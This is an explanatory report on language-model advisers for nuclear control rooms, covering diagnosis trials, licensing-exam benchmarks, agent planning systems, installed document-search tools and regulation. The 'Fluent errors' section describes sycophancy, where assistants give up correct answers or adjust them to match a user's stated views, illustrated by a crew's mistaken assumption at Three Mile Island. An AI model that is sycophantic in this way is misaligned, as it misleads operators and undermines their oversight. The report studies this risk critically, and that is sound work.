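Operators are probably more likely to follow wrong advice when they are stressed by having too much to do. One of the more consistent findings in this research is that people monitor automation poorly when they have several competing tasks, and *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* reports that people under high workload often choose to rely on an aid they know to be imperfect. Stress also narrows attention, which could have the same effect if operators focus only on the adviser's screen.

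The evidence conflicts on whether danger makes people rely more on advice. The same paper also associates heavier reliance with settings where mistakes have serious consequences. But Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments in which people checked advice more carefully when an error would have worse consequences. In one of these, the worse consequence was a smaller cash bonus for students, which is very different from a core meltdown. None of the experiments described here measured how far frightened operators follow a wrong diagnosis, so the 40% in the break-even example could be too high or too low for a real accident.

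## Language-model assistants and the rules for AI in control rooms

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word, or part of a word, from the text before it. Engineers have begun to use these models in advisers because they let an operator ask questions in ordinary language, for example why the adviser flagged a sensor as possibly faulty. Earlier advisers could only show the screens their designers had prepared.

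### Turning plant data into sentences

A language model has no information about the crew's reactor unless somebody supplies it. Engineers do this through the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. A program reads the instruments, labels each value with its name, unit and location, and adds the list to the operator's question.

A plant's procedures are usually too long to fit in the model's prompt, so the program searches them first, a method called retrieval. It cuts the documents into short passages, scores each one by how well it matches the question, and adds the best few to the prompt. The model can draw on the plant's own text this way, but only if the search finds the right passage. If the search returns the pipe-break procedure when the crew needs the one for a tube rupture, the model may follow that procedure accurately and still give an answer that is wrong for the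 plant.

The diagnosis can come from a separate program. Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024), in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to PRO-AID, the program that detected leaks in the Idaho trial of COSS. They tested the pair on a liquid sodium loop at Argonne National Laboratory, where staff added 10°C to a thermometer's reading on a heat exchanger. The hot stream in the exchanger should lose as much heat as the cold stream gains, but the false reading made the hot stream seem to lose too little.

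About a minute later, five of PRO-AID's checks failed. All five used both the faulty thermometer and the same flow meter. Another check stayed normal, probably because it used a calculated temperature instead of the thermometer's reading. A faulty flow meter would have made that check fail too, so the pattern pointed to the thermometer. GPT-4 put this diagnosis into words, listed the sensors involved and, when asked, explained why the pattern did not fit seven other faults on PRO-AID's list.

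This division of work is sensible because the diagnosis does not depend on the language model. The results were less convincing when GPT-4 had to interpret the sensor data itself. For the faulty thermometer, it cited a rise in the average and spread of the readings as a possible sign of a fault. For a healthy thermometer, it also reported a rising average and less consistent readings, then correctly concluded that the sensor was working normally, although this did not follow from the evidence it gave.

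*Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) describes a similar combination, with a nuclear example. The system sends some questions to diagnostic tools, and for others it supplements the prompt with stored facts about how the plant's parts depend on each other.

A more ambitious assistant combines live readings with a forecast. Lim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, connected GPT-4o to three water loops with electric heaters. The prompt contained the current temperatures, pressures and flows, along with the values a computer model predicted would follow an increase in power and the loop's temperature limits. In the one case they published in full, the loop was idle and the user asked what would happen if it had to supply 1.89 kilowatts of electricity.

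GPT-4o quoted the numbers correctly and pointed out the limits, but it treated a forecast as if it applied to the present. It described the heaters, at 27°C, as much colder than the expected 90°C and concluded that they were not operating at the required power. Nothing was wrong with the heaters. The 90°C was a prediction for after their power was increased, which nobody had done yet.

The forecast was also off, giving an electrical output of about 1.1 kilowatts, 42% below what the user had asked for. The assistant could not have known this, because that figure was not in its prompt. Lim and colleagues say the assistant gave detailed advice, including raising power in 5% steps with 30-second pauses, but the answer they printed recommends only a gradual adjustment. That answer is roughly 400 words long and would take more than a minute and a half to read.

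### How the models do on the operators' examination

Candidates for an American reactor operator's licence used to take a 50-question exam on reactor physics, components and thermodynamics, with a pass mark of 80% and no rounding up. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) gave fourteen of these exams, from 2015 to 2021, to Gemma 4 31B, a Google model that anyone can download. They chose it because plants often cannot send data to an outside company, and this model runs on a single workstation with no network connection.

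They also trained the model further on 3,577 other examination questions, with worked explanations written by a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash. In some tests they added retrieval from the US Energy Department's training handbooks.

| Version of Gemma 4 31B | Correct answers | Papers passed |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 51.9% | 0 of 14 |
| As released, with the better retrieval method | 64.6% | 0 of 14 |
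| Further trained | 75.6% | 4 of 14 |
| Further trained, with the better retrieval method | 79.8% | 8 of 14 |

Eight passes out of fourteen is about what one would expect from a model that answers 80% of questions correctly, because whether it passes a given paper is then a matter of chance. To pass 19 papers out of 20, it would need to answer about 87% correctly.

The extra training did not help with questions that came with a diagram or graph. On these, the original model scored 71% without retrieval and the best trained version scored 68%. With only 136 such questions, the drop could be chance, but there was clearly no gain like the one on text questions, where the score rose from 47% to 83%. An accident adviser would need to handle piping diagrams, which the crews in Roth and colleagues' study consulted when the procedures no longer covered the situation.

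On the 2015 exam paper for boiling water reactors, the best version scored 68%, 11 points below its average for that reactor type, although the original model had scored only slightly lower than usual on it. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the training questions covered the paper's topics poorly, and warn that a model in use would not sound less confident on such topics.

Stronger models would probably pass. GPT-4, which dates from March 2023, reportedly passed the American medical licensing and bar examinations without special training. GPT-4o followed in May 2024. Both are generations behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis ranked first and second in November 2026 in "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...". The errors in the two loop tests are therefore weak evidence of how often a current model would make the same mistakes.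 But a plant that must keep its data on site cannot use those two models over the internet, so the relevant comparison is with the best model it can run itself.

Even a perfect score on the exam paper would not show whether a language model could advise operators well during an accident, because the paper did not cover emergency procedures or any particular plant. Human candidates also had to pass a plant-specific examination and an operating test.

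### Agents that plan a response

Other researchers have tried using language models to work out what the crew should do. *A Novel Task-Driven Method with Evolvable Interactive Agents Using Event Trees* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes EvoTaskTree, which uses several copies of GPT-4o (often called agents), each with its own instructions.

The method starts from an event tree, a diagram that risk analysts use to trace how an accident could develop. The tree begins with an event such as a large pipe break and splits at each safety system, with one branch for success and one for failure. If emergency injection works 99% of the time, the containment sprays work 98% of the time, and their failures are independent, both work in about 97% of accidents.

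One agent narrows down the type of accident, another lists the branching points in order, and a third recommends actions. A checking agent reviews each answer during a practice phase. The program stores right and wrong answers separately. For a new accident, it adds the most similar stored example of each kind to the prompt, without changing GPT-4o.

The paper's summary reports accuracy of up to 100% on new accidents, but that figure comes from the first task, which had only three test cases. A system that was right only 40% of the time would get all three right about once in sixteen attempts. The best score was six out of seven both for the branching points and for the recommended actions. Xiao and colleagues also chose their settings using results on the test cases. The 38 accidents they used cover only eleven kinds of event, so most test cases probably closely resembled a stored example.

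EvoTaskTree also starts after diagnosis, the hardest part of the crew's work. Its agents receive the name of the accident and a description of how the plant has responded, so they do not have to identify the accident from readings. One published example combines a steam line break with a tube rupture, the combination that slowed crews in the Halden experiment. The recommended plan includes a step to verify the accident but does not explain how. It has no step for identifying which steam generator has the broken tube, and its instruction to keep "the steam generator" supplied with water does not distinguish the damaged one from the others.

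The argument behind the method also has a gap. Xiao and colleagues reason that the core cannot melt if emergency actions raise each system's chance of success to 100%. The arithmetic is correct, but good advice cannot guarantee that a system will work, because equipment such as a pump may be broken.

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to predict when the operator is likely to make a mistake. It follows the plant's readings with an LSTM neural network and matches the written procedure to the buttons and screens the operator must use. A simulated operator with realistic limits on memory and attention then works through the same steps to estimate how long they should take.

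The program uses this to calculate the chance that the operator will run out of time. It assumes that times vary around the typical value in the same proportion for every task. If a task typically takes 10 minutes, the chance of being late is about 7% with 15 minutes available and about 26% with 12. A language-model component called KRAIL separately estimates the chance of a thinking error, using the NRC's IDHEAS method.

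A "safety gate" combines the two estimates. When the risk is low, the program may help the operator move between screens. When the risk is high, it can only suggest an action and explain the risk, and the operator has to approve it. This prevents the software from acting alone, but it also gives more to read and approve to an overloaded operator, who is likely to approve a suggestion without checking it. The safeguard is therefore least reliable when the risk is high. KRAIL's estimate can also take up to two and a half minutes. By comparison, the crew at Three Mile Island cut back the injection about five minutes after the accident began.

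NuHF-Claw is the only one of these designs whose developers report a simulator study with people. Their paper gives the number of participants as three graduate students in one passage and six participants in another. The participants followed shutdown procedures for a Chinese gas-cooled reactor, and their times and workload ratings agreed well with the program's estimates. The paper reports no comparison of people working with and without the program's advice.

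| Study | Language model | People using the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dave and colleagues, sodium loop | GPT-4 | None |
| Lim and colleagues, water loops | GPT-4o | No trial with operators |
| Hwang and colleagues, examination | Gemma 4 31B | None |
| Xiao and colleagues, EvoTaskTree | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | None |
| Xiao and colleagues, NuHF-Claw | KRAIL framework | No comparison with and without advice |

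None of the five tested a licensed crew, so they don't show whether a language model improves a crew's response to an accident.

### Fluent errors, agreement and wording

A language model can produce a wrong answer on any subject, with valve numbers and reasons, in the same assured style as a right one. The test-loop answer about the cold heaters is an example. When the model makes up the content, the error is called a hallucination. Earlier advisers failed in more limited ways. An expert system with no matching rule produces no diagnosis, and a classifier at worst produces a wrong label from a short list.

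A colleague who is guessing usually hesitates, which helps people judge the advice. A language model's fluent text gives no such sign unless the designer adds a separate measure of uncertainty. Retrieval helps if the screen shows the original passage beside the answer, so that an operator can check a step against the procedure, though a hurried crew may skip this check.

Language models also tend to agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that assistants from several companies often gave up correct answers when a user questioned them, and adjusted their answers to match views the user had expressed. Developers have since worked on this tendency, but it would matter a great deal in a control room because a crew's questions contain its assumptions. At Three Mile Island an operator might have typed, "The pressuriser is nearly full.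 How do I reduce injection safely?", and instructions for doing so would have made the accident worse.

If an adviser uses only instrument readings, the crew's mistake cannot affect its diagnosis in this way. A designer can keep that advantage by running the diagnosis separately, without the operator's messages, and showing it beside every answer. The assistant in the example would then have to display "water in the loop is boiling" above its instructions for reducing the flow. Dave and colleagues' design partly does this, with one fixed command that reports PRO-AID's diagnosis and a separate one that accepts free-form questions.

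The answers also change with the wording of the prompt. In the EvoTaskTree tests, GPT-4o recommended the right actions in none of the seven cases when it had a bare description of the task, in four with a detailed description of its role, and in six with stored examples. On the first task, just asking for reasons lowered one version's score from two out of three to none. The tests include too few cases to show much about the size of the effect, but an operator under stress will not word questions as carefully as a researcher does.

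Testing becomes harder as a result, because trying ten ways of asking for help in each simulated accident would take ten times as many runs. Fixed buttons, such as "show the diagnosis" and "show the evidence against it", would avoid most of the extra runs, but they would also remove much of the freedom that made a language model attractive.

### What plants have installed

According to Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), IEEE Spectrum reported in October 2026 that companies had offered AI tools to nearly all of the 94 American reactors that year and that most had accepted. The tools mainly search documents.

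The Californian company Atomic Canyon launched the most widely available one, NIVA (Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant), in August. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), it is open to plants that belong to the industry bodies that helped develop it, including INPO and EPRI. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes it as a way to help plants navigate huge numbers of documents. Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors, was among the companies that tried it during a six-month pilot.

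NIVA searches the industry's shared knowledge. A related product, Neutron, works inside a plant and connects to its procedures, maintenance history and engineering records, World Nuclear News reports. A worker types a question and the software searches the plant's private servers for the answer, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Atomic Canyon announced the first installation, at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, in November 2024. The plant's owner hoped to cut searches from hours to seconds, Communications of the ACM reported. Another company, Nuclearn, has more than 65 American partners and sells software that helps with regulatory paperwork and with finding how a plant solved similar problems before.

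None of these products advises a crew during an accident. IEEE Spectrum wrote that the Nuclearn and NIVA models "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026) that Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, does not expect AI to make operating decisions in the short or long term.

The boundary may be less firm in practice. In a slow accident, engineers in the support centre would need old event reports, drawings and procedures, and they would be tempted to use a tool that finds them in seconds. The tool would then be acting as an adviser without having been tested as one. Atomic Canyon and Idaho National Laboratory plan an open set of tests for language models in nuclear work, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks*. Those tests could measure how accurate the answers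 are, but not how a crew would use them.

Nuclearn and the simulator company GSE Solutions are also adding AI to operator training simulators, to teach trainees and analyse what they do, according to Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators*. Training is a safer place to start, because an instructor can correct mistakes and no reactor depends on the answer. Researchers could also use these simulators to measure what existing research has not, such as how often licensed operators give up a correct diagnosis when an assistant contradicts it.

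Some governments and companies want AI to do more than advise operators. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented ADANES, the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System. Zaremba (2026), in *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?*, describes it as a five-layer AI system meant to control reactors from design to decommissioning, and objects that nobody can inspect the reasoning of current language models in the way nuclear safety requires. ADANES is also the name of a type of reactor that needs a particle beam to keep its chain reaction going. Switching off the beam stops the reaction, but the fuel still produces decay heat and needs cooling.

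Microsoft has committed $60 million to a partnership with the US Energy Department that includes automating reactor control at national laboratories (Larson 2026, *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*). At an IAEA symposium in December 2025, an Energy Department official outlined a future in which nuclear plants power AI and AI shapes nuclear power. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports that talks there described AI running the plants.

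Research on such control is at an early stage. Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, trained a small language model to move control rods in a simulated reactor. The model brought the power to within 1% of the target in 6% of runs after training on 1,000 examples, and in 92% of runs after training on 100,000. The tests did not include the faulty sensors and abnormal conditions that occur in accidents.

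### What regulators ask for

American rules already limit what software can do in a control room. Only a licensed operator, or a trainee under an operator's supervision, may work a reactor's controls. Cybersecurity rules also lead plants to isolate the networks that carry safety and control signals, often with devices that let data out but not in. An assistant outside that barrier could receive readings but not send commands back.

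The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (NUREG-2261, 2023) covers fiscal years 2023 to 2027. It mostly concerns the agency's own preparation, including training staff and deciding how to review applications, and sets no technical standard for advisers. It also offers a useful scale of how much a plant might rely on AI. At level 1, AI provides insights that do not affect safety or control. At level 2, it makes recommendations that could affect safety or control, and a person checks and carries out those recommendations. At level 3, AI makes decisions under human supervision, and at level 4 it works alone. NIVA fits level 1, and an accident adviser would be at level 2.

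A year later, Southwest Research Institute looked for places where AI might not fit the NRC's existing guidance, and found gaps that included training and human factors. The NRC's regulations are also changing, because a presidential order of May 2025 told the agency to complete a wholesale revision of them within 18 months.

The NRC guidance that bears most directly on advisers, the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711), predates language models. It sets out twelve topics for reviewing a control room, including past operating experience, analysis of operators' tasks, staffing, procedures and training. Near the end of the process, crews use the finished design in a simulator to work through a range of accidents, including some in which displays or controls fail. Reviewers look at what the crews achieve with the whole control room. The language-model studies lack this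 evidence. A thorough test of an adviser would also include accidents in which its advice is wrong.

In September 2024 the American, British and Canadian regulators published a joint paper of non-binding advice, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It advises developers to start with established nuclear safety practice, consider how people will work with the system, and manage it throughout its life, including when its data or model changes. The care a system needs depends on the consequences of a failure and on how independently the AI acts. The regulators also acknowledge that there is no accepted way to calculate how often an AI component will fail, so designers should make sure the plant stays safe if one does.

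The IAEA's guidance is likewise not binding unless a country adopts it. Its safety guide on human factors, SSG-51, recommends that designers consider operators from the start and validate the design with them. The guide was written for control rooms in general, so it also covers an adviser on a control-room screen.

European law is more specific about human oversight. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or override it, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

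It is less clear whether the duties would cover an accident adviser. The Act lists safety components in the supply of electricity as high-risk, and its preamble describes these as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people. The maker of an adviser could argue that the crew provides the protection and the software only informs the crew. The Act also makes exceptions for narrow or preparatory tasks, which would probably cover a document search. Awareness is also a modest requirement, since the warning that Manzey and colleagues gave their students did not prevent automation bias.

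### Is an adviser safety equipment?

US regulations treat equipment as safety-related if the plant relies on it in an accident to keep the cooling loop intact, shut the reactor down, or prevent or limit a dangerous release. This includes an injection pump but normally not an AI adviser, if the crew can manage the accident with its ordinary instruments and procedures.

Safety-related equipment is regulated much more strictly than other equipment. It has to meet strict quality rules at every stage from design to maintenance, and safety-related computers must also meet requirements for independence and testing. A plant can sometimes install other equipment without asking the NRC first, if a written evaluation finds, among other things, that the change will not noticeably raise the chance of an accident or of a safety system failing. The NRC set a precedent with the safety parameter display,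 which it required plants to have but did not require to meet the standards for safety-grade equipment, provided that a fault in the display could not disturb the safety systems.

This approach is reasonable because regulators have limited time, and a pump that fails to start is a more certain problem than a screen that goes blank. Automatic systems and symptom-based procedures protect the core whether or not the adviser works. Requiring a language model to meet the standards for safety software would amount to a ban, because nobody can yet show that one does. A ban would do harm if a good adviser would prevent some accidents from getting worse.

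The reasoning works well for an adviser that stops working but badly for one that gives wrong advice, because the crew can then switch off the equipment that the strict rules protect. Suppose an injection system fails once in 1,000 accidents. If an adviser is wrong in 5% of accidents and misleads the crew in 40% of those, it misleads them in 2% of accidents, 20 times as often as the injection system fails. Not all of the resulting errors would stop the injection, and the crew would have made some of them anyway, but the adviser could still affect the core's safety more than the quality of the pumps does.

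The classification also assumes that the crew independently checks the adviser's recommendations. If the crew doesn't, the joint paper's two questions, about consequences and independence, could give too low a rating. An adviser formally has no independence because it cannot move a valve, but it has considerable independence in practice if a tired crew accepts nearly everything it recommends. How much depends on the crew's behavior, which cannot be established by inspecting the software.

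On balance, the critics are right that the present line between safety and non-safety equipment falls in the wrong place, but holding an adviser to the same hardware standards as a safety pump would not fix the problem, because nuclear-grade hardware does not correct a wrong diagnosis. A better rule would set the level of scrutiny by the consequences of the crew believing wrong advice. A tool for finding maintenance records would need little review. An adviser that names an accident or recommends stopping a pump would have to go through simulator trials with licensed crews, with deliberate errors in its advice, before a plant could switch it on. The NRC's human-factors process already has a place for such trials, so the change would mostly consist of making them compulsory for equipment that now counts as non-safety.
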